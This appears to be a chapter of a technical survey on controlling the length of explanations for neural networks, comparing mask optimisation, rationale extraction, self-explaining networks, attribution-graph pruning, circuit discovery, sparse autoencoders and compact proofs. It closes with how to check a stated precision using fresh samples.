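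Searching through all sets of pixels is infeasible, so the method replaces the set with a *mask* s, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the pixel keeps its value, at 0 it takes a random value n, and in between it takes a blend:

$$y_i = s_i x_i + (1-s_i)\,n_i.$$

The program looks for the mask that minimises

$$D(s) + \lambda \sum_i s_i.$$

1. It starts with every mask value at 0.2.
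2. It estimates the mean and variance of the network's output under random filling. To avoid sampling, it passes approximate means and variances through the network layer by layer, treating the signals in each layer as normally distributed. The distortion is half the squared gap between Φ(x) and the mean, plus half the variance.
3. It moves each mask value in the direction that lowers the total, keeping it between 0 and 1.
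4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the total stops falling. A better mask may still exist elsewhere.

Raising λ increases the penalty for each pixel in the mask, so the mask shrinks and the distortion tends to grow. Macdonald and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for handwritten digits and λ = 0.05 for colour photographs, and tuned each value on a single image. Neither value would suit another network, because the right λ depends on the scale of the output. They explained the network's score before its conversion to a probability, and this score has no fixed range. Doubling all such scores would leave every label unchanged but quadruple the distortion, so λ would have to quadruple too to produce the same mask. Distortion measured on such scores also no longer translates into precision.

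The masks were tested by starting from random images, restoring the original pixels in order of mask value, and recording the distortion along the way. This traces an approximate trade-off curve. On 50 digits, the distortion fell faster with these masks than with any of seven other methods. On 50 photographs, it fell fastest at first, but other methods did better after more pixels had been restored.

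Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, replaced the price with a budget, because λ determines the size only indirectly and takes manual tuning:

$$\min_s D(s) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i s_i \le k.$$

At each step, their program uses the gradient to estimate which pixels, up to k of them, would reduce the distortion most, and moves the mask part of the way towards them. The mask never exceeds the budget, because a blend of two masks within the budget is also within it. Averaging the masks for several budgets ordered the pixels better than the original method did. However, the budget limits only the sum of the mask's values, so forty half-kept pixels count the same as twenty fully kept ones. Someone who wants a reason in the strict sense still has to round the mask and measure the precision of the result. *A Rate-Distortion Framework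 for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to any differentiable model, with examples from audio and simulated cities.

### One penalty, three precisions

A penalty sets how much a feature must improve reliability to be worth keeping, but unlike a threshold or a length limit, it guarantees neither a minimum reliability nor a maximum length. With 0/1 outputs and λ = 0.1, a feature is worth keeping if it lowers the error by more than 0.2.

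The table shows how much the result can vary in the five-feature model. It applies the same λ to three inputs, with uniform completions, and compares the results with a threshold of δ = 0.85.

| Input | Label | Lowest error with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 features | Reason at λ = 0.1 | Its precision | Reason at δ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.75, 0.5, 0.125, 0, 0 | {1, 3} | 0.875 | {1, 3} |
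| (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.75, 0.5, 0.375, 0.25, 0 | {1} | 0.5 | {1, 2, 4, 5} |
| (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.25, 0, 0, 0, 0 | {1} | 1 | {1} |

For the second input, half the error plus 0.1 per feature gives 0.375, 0.35, 0.3875, 0.425 and 0.4 for zero to four features, so the lowest score is for one feature. The second and third inputs both get a reason that names only feature 1, but it fails for half the completions of the second input and none of the third, a difference that the value of λ does not show. The value also doesn't show that lowering λ to 0.08 lengthens the second reason from one feature to four, raises its precision to 1 and leaves the other two reasons unchanged.

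Anyone who uses a penalty therefore has to measure precision afterwards for each explained input. To meet a precision threshold, a program can lower λ in steps and stop at the first reason that passes. Under the sampling bound given earlier, a check with a γ of 0.05 takes about 4,600 completions to estimate precision within two percentage points. The checks have to share the total γ.

Software can also adjust λ automatically. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) does this while training a network that breaks a language model's reasoning steps into features. The method raises λ when feature activity is above a preset target and lowers it when activity is below. This controls the average over many inputs, but not the length for any one of them, and it does not control precision.

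### Rationales with a target share

For text, researchers often train a new model that must base its output on a short passage, called a rationale. In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) train two networks together, an explainer and a predictor. The explainer takes the whole text as input and gives each sentence j a probability $p_j$ of being kept. The predictor receives only the kept sentences and predicts the label.

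The information bottleneck is a principle for compressing data: keep as little information as possible about the input, and as much as possible about the label. Paranjape and colleagues derive a training loss from it:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[-\log q(y \mid \text{kept sentences})] + \beta \sum_j \text{KL}(p_j \,\|\, \pi).$$

The first term is large when the predictor gives the correct label y a low probability. In the second, π is the share of sentences the user wants to keep, and the KL divergence measures how far $p_j$ is from π:

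$$\text{KL}(p_j \,\|\, \pi) = p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{\pi} + (1-p_j)\ln\frac{1-p_j}{1-\pi}.$$

For π = 0.2, the penalty is zero when the explainer keeps a sentence with probability 0.2. It is 0.22β for dropping a sentence with certainty and 1.61β for keeping one with certainty. The explainer will therefore keep a sentence with certainty only if that helps the predictor enough to outweigh the larger penalty.

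The table compares the target with the average share the explainer kept and the share kept under a capped penalty, which applies λ only to the excess over the target. The last three columns give the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, for models that used the full text, the sentences the bottleneck kept, or the sentences people marked.

| Dataset | Target share | Bottleneck | Capped penalty | F1, full text | F1, bottleneck | F1, human selection |
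|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 89.5 | 84.7 | 91.8 |
| MultiRC (reading) | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 66.8 | 62.1 | 76.6 |
| Movies (reviews) | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 91.0 | 84.0 | 97.0 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 65.6 | 65.2 | 85.9 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 52.1 | 46.3 | 71.7 |

Averaged over sampled selections, the bottleneck came within two percentage points of every target, while the capped penalty fell far short on three datasets. In use, the system ranks the sentences and keeps the same share of every text, regardless of how many sentences are needed.

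Using less text lowered F1 by 0.4 to 7 points. Models that used only the sentences people had marked did better than models with the full text, so brevity alone does not explain the loss. The people who marked the sentences may have known the right answer, which would inflate those models' scores. Still, when Paranjape and colleagues gave the explainer human selections for a quarter of the training texts, F1 rose to 88.8 on FEVER and 66.4 on MultiRC, almost the full-text level. When they varied π on FEVER, longer rationales made the predictions more accurate but agreed less with the sentences people had chosen.

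A rationale of this kind is an exact sufficient reason for the predictor alone, because the predictor never receives the other sentences. But the explainer takes the whole text as input, so changing an omitted sentence can make it select a different passage, which can change the label. The precision of a rationale for the whole system is therefore unknown until someone measures it.

The rationale can still expose a mistake. For example, the system labelled a negative review of *Babe: Pig in the City* as positive, and its rationale contained praise for the first *Babe* film.

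### Networks that output their own reasons

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, train one network to produce both a label and a reason. Next to the label, the network gives each feature a score between 0 and 1, and the reason consists of the features that score at least 0.5. During training, the program keeps those features, fills in the rest and runs the network a second time. The loss has three parts:

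$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + L_{\text{faith}} + \xi\, L_{\text{card}}.$$

The prediction loss $L_{\text{pred}}$ compares the label with the correct answer. The faithfulness loss $L_{\text{faith}}$ compares the second output with the first label, and the cardinality loss $L_{\text{card}}$ adds up the feature scores. The user controls length through ξ.

The other features can be filled in three ways. *Baseline* filling uses a fixed value, such as black or a marker for a hidden word. *Probabilistic* filling draws random values. *Robust* filling searches for the small changes most likely to alter the label. In the image experiments, each pixel value could change by at most 0.12.

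The next table gives the average size of the reasons as a share of the input, and their faithfulness, measured as the share of test images whose reason held under robust filling. The comparison methods explained ordinary networks. SIS removes features until the model's confidence drops, and gradient search learns a mask much as rate-distortion explanations do.

| Dataset | Anchors | SIS | Gradient search | Self-explaining network | Its change in accuracy, in points |
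|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 9.0%, 97.5% | 2.4%, 98.1% | 40.4%, 97.6% | 1.4%, 99.3% | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 20.9%, 86.5% | 0.9%, 84.6% | 60.7%, 92.4% | 13.0%, 90.4% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 20.3%, 88.9% | 0.15%, 77.3% | 79.0%, 90.9% | 0.46%, 80.9% | −4.7 |

The network's clearest gain is speed. On ImageNet it produced a reason in about 0.0001 seconds, while the other methods took 2 to 4.5 minutes. But nearly one in five of its ImageNet reasons failed, and the true share may be higher because a search for harmful changes can miss some. Faithfulness is also an average over images, so it doesn't show how precise any particular reason is.

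Another problem is that a very short reason may be true of the network but explain little about digits. With random filling, the digit network's reasons averaged 0.65 percent of the image, or about five pixels, and 99.1 percent of them held. Five pixels can hardly show the shape of a 6. Because the same network learns both to choose the pixels and to classify the image from them, it could learn a code in which the positions of the unchanged pixels signal the digit.

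For text, the trained network's reasons were not short. On film reviews, they took up 29 percent of the words when a marker replaced the rest and 50 percent when random words did, and they held for 98.1 and 95.7 percent of reviews, respectively. SIS did about as well on an ordinary model with the marker, using 23 percent of the words and holding for 97.9 percent of reviews. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the trained network's reasons with the marker held in 95.9 percent of cases, against 49.3 percent for SIS, but were three times as long. Accuracy fell by less than one point on both text datasets.

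On digits with black filling, Bassan and colleagues found that raising ξ made the reasons shorter and less faithful. As ξ approached zero, the size settled at 50 percent of the image instead of 100. They attribute this to the cutoff of 0.5, since about half the scores start above it by chance and almost nothing moves them without a size loss. The text reasons with random filling, at 50 and 54 percent, are close to this default, so the size loss may have been too weak there. If so, those figures do not measure how many words the model needs. Trying another ξ means training the network again, which takes about twice the computation of ordinary training.

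### When the masked input is unlike any real one

Masked inputs, like many of the completions that Anchors makes, can be unlike anything in the network's training data, so its output may reflect that difference rather than the missing information. In the digit experiments of Bassan and colleagues, the reasons from Anchors held for 97.5 percent of images under small harmful changes to the other pixels, 91.1 percent when those pixels were filled at random, and only 16.1 percent when they were black.

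In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show that blacking out irrelevant parts of a brain scan can change a network's correct diagnosis of a tumour to "healthy", even though the tumour is still in plain view. Researchers call this effect *missingness bias* because the errors lean systematically towards one label.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that people misread explanations made by giving a model inputs unlike its training data. Suppose a model learns to rate single words as positive or negative, and a program explains a rating by replacing the word with a marker and checking how the rating changes. The marker never occurred in the training data, so the model's response to it depends largely on its starting weights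 and training settings, whereas people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

Their remedy is to add a masked copy of every text in a training batch, which keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the words and has the same label. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and made the models much more robust to masking. Bassan and colleagues object that random masking may hide the words that matter, and present their own training method as a way to choose what to mask. Both remedies produce a new model, so neither helps someone who has to explain decisions an existing model has already made.

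Another remedy takes less computation and does not change the network's weights. Sridhar and colleagues apply a linear correction to the network's output scores, with only six adjustable numbers when there are two labels. They fit the correction so that the corrected output for a masked input agrees with the network's label for the complete input. This often reduced the bias more than retraining did, although retraining worked better on the brain scans. The correction requires access to the scores, which some commercial language models do not provide. A reason computed this way also describes the corrected model, so anyone who relies on it should use the correction for real decisions too.

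Some networks can process an input with parts left out. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them as a list, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) proposes dropping patches from that list instead of blackening them. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples of masked images that vision transformers still classify correctly but ResNet-50, an older type of network, does not. For text, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, fill the gaps with padding, the empty symbols that bring texts to equal length and that language models learn to ignore during training.

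Macdonald and colleagues chose simple random noise as the filling in their 2021 paper because more realistic filling, which adapts to the data, can hide how a classifier reasons. For example, if a program keeps only a dog's ear and a generator paints a plausible dog around it, the classifier still labels the image "dog" even if it ignores ears.

### Larger vision and language models

Recent work on vision models often drops the penalty and tests only whether the label survives. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique that programmers use to isolate the part of an input that crashes a program. Its units are signals late in the network rather than pixels, and it removes them by setting them to zero. It removes half of the units, keeps the removal if the label stays the same, and otherwise tries smaller groups. It ends with a set from which no single unit can be removed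 without changing the label. Where the signals contribute independently to the output, a faster version tests each one only once, which Khadka and colleagues state gives the same guarantee. On 1,000 chest X-rays, the highlighted regions overlapped with radiologists' markings 45 percent better than those of the best competing method.

These sets are weaker as sufficient reasons than they look. In a vision transformer, each patch's signals have already mixed with those of other patches, and the method always keeps one extra signal that summarises the whole image. The rest of the image can therefore affect the label even when the set contains only a few patches.

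*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the guarantee of exact reasons. It computes limits on the network's output while pixels vary within a set range, and discards pixels that provably cannot change the label. Its reasons were smaller than those of VERIX+, an earlier formal method, and took less time to compute on medium-sized and large networks. Choosing larger features can also shorten a reason. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) explains five vision models with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts instead of pixels.

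For language models, the prompt can serve as the list of features. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) deleted parts of the worked examples in prompts, as long as the content of the output stayed the same. On average they could remove 65.3 percent of the characters. The deletions removed ordinary prose and left mostly identifiers and stated constraints. Because they only deleted text, the result does not show how often the output's content would stay the same if other text replaced what was removed. *WASD* (2026) sets a precision threshold for language models, but it explains outputs with neurons instead of words.

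Asking a model which parts of its input were enough is simpler than measuring this, but the model's answer needs to be tested like any other explanation. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) asked ten models that process both images and text whether the evidence they had was sufficient, and whether restoring a missing image or text would change their answers. The study then restored the missing part to check these responses. The models tended to overstate how sufficient the available evidence was.

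## Length controls for explanations of a network's internal workings

A sufficient reason only identifies parts of the input. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to describe how the network computes its output from the input. A full account of one output can involve millions of connections, so mechanistic explanations need a length control even more than sufficient reasons do. Their error is the network behaviour they fail to reproduce.

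A *circuit* is part of a network that carries out a particular task. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites a model's internal signals as a short list of active patterns, each of which ideally represents one concept. An *attribution graph* shows how these patterns influenced one another and the output for a single input. Researchers call the patterns features, but these *internal features* differ from the input features that make up a reason.

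### Pruning an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain single outputs of Anthropic's language models. They train a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder, to imitate some of the model's layers. They then run the model on one prompt and draw a graph whose nodes are the input tokens (words or pieces of words), the active internal features, the most likely next tokens, and *error nodes* for whatever the transcoder got wrong. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. For example, when the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters.

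Around a hundred internal features are active per token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the program ranks and prunes them.

1. Take the absolute value of every edge and rescale, so that the edges entering each node sum to 1. Call the resulting table of shares A.
2. Multiply the shares along every path between two nodes and add up the paths:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

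3. Read off each node's influence on the likely next tokens, weighted by their probabilities.
4. Keep the most influential nodes until they hold 80 percent of the total influence.
5. Score each remaining edge by its share times the influence of the node it enters, and keep the top edges until they hold 98 percent.

The 80 percent is a share of the nodes' summed influence, which can differ from the share of the output that the graph explains. Suppose the output gets 60 percent of its input from node P, 30 percent from Q and 10 percent from R, and P gets all of its input from S. The influences of P, S, Q and R are 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 1.6. At a threshold of 75 percent, the program keeps only P and S, because their influences add up to 1.2, but the output loses the 40 percent of its input that came from Q and R. The sum counts the path through S and P twice because both nodes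 lie on it.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore also report a *completeness score*, which measures how much of the nodes' input comes from nodes that the graph shows, rather than from error nodes or pruned ones. The score gives influential nodes more weight. The table below shows their figures for one prompt that asks for an acronym. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness | Nodes saved per percentage point lost, from the row above |
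|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 | 25 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 6 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 | 2 |

The first cuts lose by far the least completeness, and the default setting prunes well past them. On this prompt, a threshold of 0.90 would be better for a reader who can work through 137 nodes. In general, the default settings leave about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, and lower completeness by about 20 percent. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep the important paths in a graph that people can still read.

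Anthropic released open tools for making these graphs in May 2025. The library, described in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), lets users set the share of node influence and of edge influence to keep. Its PyPI page lists command-line defaults of 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges, with a cap of 7,500 feature nodes. Other papers, including *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), use these values.

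Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* describes a website where people can also make graphs from their own prompts. The graph file stores each node's influence, so the page can prune the graph again without rerunning the model. Lowering the threshold removes the weakest nodes first. Users can click a remaining node to see which nodes affect it most, pin the nodes they care about, and merge similar ones into a "supernode".

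Merging is a second length control. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates it, starting from a threshold of 0.95 and typically ending with 30 to 50 named supernodes. Readers have fewer items to take in, but they have to trust that the members of each group have the same function.

The same threshold can produce graphs of different sizes. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied the 80 percent rule to 86 internal features of a model that generates images from text. The median graph kept 310 nodes for features on the image side and 493 for features on the text side, although the text graphs were smaller before pruning. Influence on the image side came mostly from a few nodes, so the program needed fewer nodes to reach 80 percent.

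Some errors remain at any threshold, because the graph describes a stand-in for the model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced layers of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, which imitates those layers, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. To build a graph for a prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back in as constants and hold the model's attention fixed. The stand-in then reproduces the model's output exactly on that prompt, but it may compute that output differently.

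They tested this by switching features off in the real model. The effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graph, a good but far from perfect match, and predictions got worse as more layers separated the features. Because the graph treats attention as fixed, it also misses some of the most interesting steps. In one example, the model correctly answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended by picking option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature active on tokens after "(B)" but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, and no pruning threshold can add that step because it is missing from the full graph.

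### Circuit size and faithfulness

A circuit usually explains how a network performs a task on many inputs. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) defines the search as finding the smallest circuit that preserves the behaviour to at least a set degree, which has the same form as a precision threshold.

Conmy and colleagues pioneered the automatic search for circuits with ACDC in 2023. ACDC works backwards from the output and replaces the signal on each edge with one from a different input. It deletes the edge if the output changes by less than a threshold. Like a penalty per pixel, this threshold limits the damage from each deletion but not the total damage. ACDC also has to run the model again for every edge. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating all the effects from gradients, but its circuits are less faithful.

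More recent methods address speed, false discoveries and control over size. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* uses attribution patching to narrow down the network, then applies a slower, more faithful method to what is left. This was 46 percent faster than the baselines, with no loss of faithfulness. *Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* selects edges with a single global threshold and adds a statistical test to limit false discoveries, since other methods can include components that have no effect. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) presents s-Trace, which instead lets the user set the size and finds a subgraph of that size that approximates the model's output.

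*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) prunes down to single neurons. It found smaller circuits than coarser methods do, with the same task performance, because the components those methods keep contain many irrelevant neurons. Circuit sizes are hard to compare between papers that prune different units, since a circuit of ten whole layers can contain far more of a network than a circuit of 200 neurons.

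Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a cleaner comparison, with the same search, units and error measure for two kinds of check. Both versions delete components one at a time as long as the circuit's output stays within a tolerance ε of the full network's output. The usual version checks this on sampled inputs. The certified version requires

$$\|f_C(z) - f(z)\| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } z \text{ in a small neighbourhood of the samples.}$$

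A neighbourhood contains infinitely many inputs, so nobody can test them all. Hadad and colleagues joined the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input, then passed it to a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than ε. They did this for 100 batches of inputs per dataset, with one circuit per batch.

| Dataset | Unit | Sampled check: size, share that hold throughout | Certified check: size, share that hold | Time per circuit |
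|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | filters | 16.5, 46.5% | 19.2, 100% | 0.2 s, 50 min |
| MNIST (digits) | neurons | 12.6, 19.2% | 15.8, 100% | 0.3 s, 10 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | filters | 28.9, 27.6% | 29.6, 100% | 0.1 s, 17 min |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | filters | 5.8, 9.5% | 6.8, 100% | 0.01 s, 3 min |

The certified circuits were only 2 to 26 percent larger, so the main drawback of the guarantee is the extra computing time. A second experiment varied the signals outside the circuit instead of the input. Circuits found with those signals fixed at zero or at their averages held in 33 to 63 percent of cases, while certified circuits of about the same size held in all cases. On MNIST the certified circuits were smaller, with 17 neurons instead of 19 or 20. All of these networks are small image classifiers, and current verifiers cannot handle the largest models.

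Deleting components one at a time has the same problem here as it does for reasons. A circuit may remain valid after losing two components that cancel each other out, but not after losing only one of them. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the circuit must remain valid when the input and the outside signals change at the same time, and the range of signals includes everything the inputs can produce and every mixture of those signals. Adding a component then never breaks a valid circuit, so one pass of deletion ends with a minimal one.

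### Active features and reconstruction loss in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder turns a list of internal signals x into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the nonzero ones. The length of the explanation is the number of active features per token, and the error is the squared distance between x and the rebuilt version. One common design fixes only the average number of active features, so the number varies from token to token.

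Ameisen and colleagues report that the largest transcoder on their 18-layer model had 88 active features per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a more capable model, had 235 and still had an error of 21.7 percent.

A second setting is the size of the dictionary, the full set of features the autoencoder can use. Larger dictionaries rebuild the signals better but can make individual features less reliable. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature responded to "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the matching feature no longer responded to "Lily", because a new feature responded to that name instead.

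This happens because the autoencoder is trained to use few active features. A full description of "Lily" would use two features, one for female words and one for the name. If the name's feature also encodes that the word is female, the autoencoder can reconstruct the input equally well with one fewer active feature. But the general feature then stays inactive on "Lily", an exception that the label "female words" doesn't reveal.

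Bussmann and colleagues reduce the problem with nested dictionaries, which they name after Russian dolls. For the language model Gemma-2-2B they used sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, where each dictionary contains all the smaller ones. Training minimises the sum of their errors,

$$\sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the version rebuilt from the first m features only. The early features have to describe everything on their own, so they stay general, and the later ones can add detail.

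At an average of 40 active features per token, the nested version explained 70 percent of the variance in the signals, compared with 72 percent for a standard autoencoder. In a test on features for a word's first letter, specialised features took over cases from the general one at a rate of 0.05 in the nested version, compared with 0.49 in the standard one. The nested version needed an average of one feature per letter, while the standard version needed three. Two points of variance seems a small loss for features that match their labels. With more active features, the language model predicted text about equally well from either version's reconstruction. The nested version took about 50 percent longer to train.

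The levels do not give perfect control over the amount of detail. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the useful features are not guaranteed to stay the same across training runs or when the number of active features changes. A user who retrains with more active features may therefore get a different set of features instead of a more detailed version of the old set.

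### Proof length and guaranteed accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn an explanation of a network into a proof that it reaches at least a certain accuracy. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their explanation is that the network attends far more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to.

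Running the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, proves its exact accuracy without any explanation. A shorter proof uses the explanation to skip most of this work. Where the explanation leaves something unspecified, the proof assumes the values that would reduce accuracy most. A vague or wrong explanation therefore lowers the guaranteed accuracy but not the network's real accuracy. In the table, a proof's length is the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute it, rounded to a power of two.

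| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| nothing; it runs every input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| the network's division into attention, copying and a direct path | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| also how attention depends on the size of a number | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| the same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 2²¹ | 0.349 |

The first step makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next makes it only 16 times shorter and lowers the guarantee by 25 points. Guarantees also vary widely among proofs of similar length, from 0.702 to practically zero for those of about 2²¹ operations.

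The cruder method in the last row adds up worst cases that cannot occur together, for instance by giving the same number one value in the first term and another in the second. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures an explanation's accuracy by the tightness of the bound and its simplicity by the shortness of the proof, so a better explanation improves one without worsening the other. Gross and colleagues found some support for this, since at a fixed proof length, guarantees were higher for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely.

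Worst-case assumptions also compound. Approximating one combined attention matrix by a simple pattern gave a small error, but separately approximating each of the matrices that produce it, and assuming that their errors combine in the worst way, gave an error bound orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. These networks have a single layer, and the problem may well be worse in deeper ones.

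### What these errors leave out

Precision comes from changing the rest of the input and counting how often the label survives. The measures for internal explanations test something else.

| Explanation | What the test changes | What counts as error |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason | the rest of the input | the share of completions with another label |
| Attribution graph | nothing | the share of influence from missing nodes |
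| Circuit | signals outside the circuit, and sometimes the input | the distance between two outputs |
| Sparse autoencoder | nothing | the squared distance between two sets of signals |
| Compact proof | whatever the explanation leaves open, set to its worst value | the gap between proven and real accuracy |

Measuring precision, or how often an output would stay the same, still requires choosing a reference distribution and running the model, because precision can't be calculated from any of these errors. For example, a completeness of 0.70 does not mean that 70 percent of similar prompts get the same output, and 70 percent of explained variance does not mean that the model would keep 70 percent of its answers.

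A common objection to small circuits is that they can match a network on average and still misdescribe individual cases. The five-feature model from the start shows that this is possible. Treat it as a network with five connections, keep those from features 1 and 3, and fix the other three at their averages under the uniform distribution, which add up to 1. The circuit then returns 1 exactly when

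$$5x_1 - 3x_3 + 1 \ge 5.$$

The circuit's average sum is 2, the same as the full model's. Both return 1 for 8 of the 32 inputs, and they agree on 30 of the 32. But for the applicant (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), the model returns 1 and the circuit returns 0. Unlike a sufficient reason, which can fail only for other inputs, a circuit can be wrong about the instance it is used to explain. Anyone who uses a circuit to explain one person's result should therefore first check that it reproduces that result.

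Experiments by Hadad and colleagues partly support the objection. More than half of the circuits found by sampling failed somewhere close to the inputs used to find them. The test is strict, since a single point outside the tolerance counts as a failure even if the label stays the same. The certified circuits were hardly larger, so the failures came mainly from checking too few inputs rather than from the circuits' small size.

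Gross and colleagues' account of their networks has a similar gap. The networks do not reliably copy the smallest numbers, roughly those below 7. This matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in 2,401 of the 16.8 million inputs, or about 0.014 percent. These cases would barely affect an average, but "it copies the largest number" may be the wrong explanation for an input such as 3, 1, 5 and 2.

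## Checking a reason and reporting its remaining error

Anyone who can query a model can check a stated precision. Suppose a lender's software gives the reason "income is low and debts are high" with a precision of 0.97. An employee can check that figure as follows.

1. Get the instance, the reason, the threshold δ, the reference distribution and the rule for what counts as the same output.
2. Confirm that the instance matches the reason and gets the stated label.
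3. Measure the precision of the empty reason for comparison.
4. Decide how many completions to draw and how many exceptions to accept.
5. Draw new completions, run the model on them, and save every exception.
6. Repeat step 5 within each group that matters.

If the reason leaves only about fifteen binary features free, a program can check every completion and compute the exact precision under any known distribution; otherwise, it has to estimate the precision by sampling.

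### Why the completions must be new

A search keeps the best-scoring of many candidate reasons, and part of that high score may be luck. Suppose a program tests 20 candidates, each with a true precision of 0.90, on 50 completions each. The best score will average 0.97, and in nine searches out of ten it will be at least 0.96. None of the candidates meets a threshold of 0.95, but the program will usually report one that seems to. On 50 new completions, that reason will average 0.90.

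This effect is known as the winner's curse. Obregon (2026) suggests in *RCProb* that it likely explains the overconfidence of RuleCOSI+, a program that replaces an ensemble of decision trees with a short list of rules. RuleCOSI+ repeatedly measures precision on the training data while it combines and shortens the rules. Across 23 datasets, more than 70 percent of its finished rules had a stated probability of exactly 1. For rules that applied to fewer than ten held-out cases, the stated probability was about 0.2 too high on average.

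One of these rules predicts that freezing a wart will work for patients aged 50 or under who are treated within about eight months. It was right for all 33 matching patients in the training data, but for only six of seven new ones. Even if someone had chosen the rule in advance, 33 successes out of 33 would show only that its precision was at least about 0.91, at 95 percent confidence. These rules predict patient outcomes rather than a model's output, and Obregon did not test the winner's curse separately from other causes. But any search that picks reasons by their measured precision can go wrong in the same way.

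Anchors widens its confidence bounds to account for the number of candidates. This keeps its guarantee valid, but the winning candidate's average score can still be too high. Scoring the winner again on new completions solves this problem and requires only more model calls. If the reference distribution is a dataset, someone has to set aside rows for this check before the search starts.

### How many completions to draw

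The simplest test accepts no exceptions. If the true precision is below 0.95, the chance that n independent completions all keep the label is below $0.95^n$. This chance is at most 5 percent when

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4,$$

so 59 completions without an exception support a precision of at least 0.95 at 95 percent confidence. Replacing 0.95 with 0.99 in the denominator gives 298.1, or 299 completions.

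This test needs few completions, but it rejects many good reasons. A reason with a precision of 0.98 passes the 59-completion test only 30 percent of the time. Allowing a few exceptions would let more good reasons pass, but it requires more completions.

| Exceptions allowed | Completions to support 0.95 | Completions to support 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
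| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |

With 208 completions and up to five exceptions allowed, the same reason passes about three times in four. The tester has to choose a row before drawing any completions, because continuing to 93 after finding an exception in the first 59 gives a bad reason a second chance to pass.

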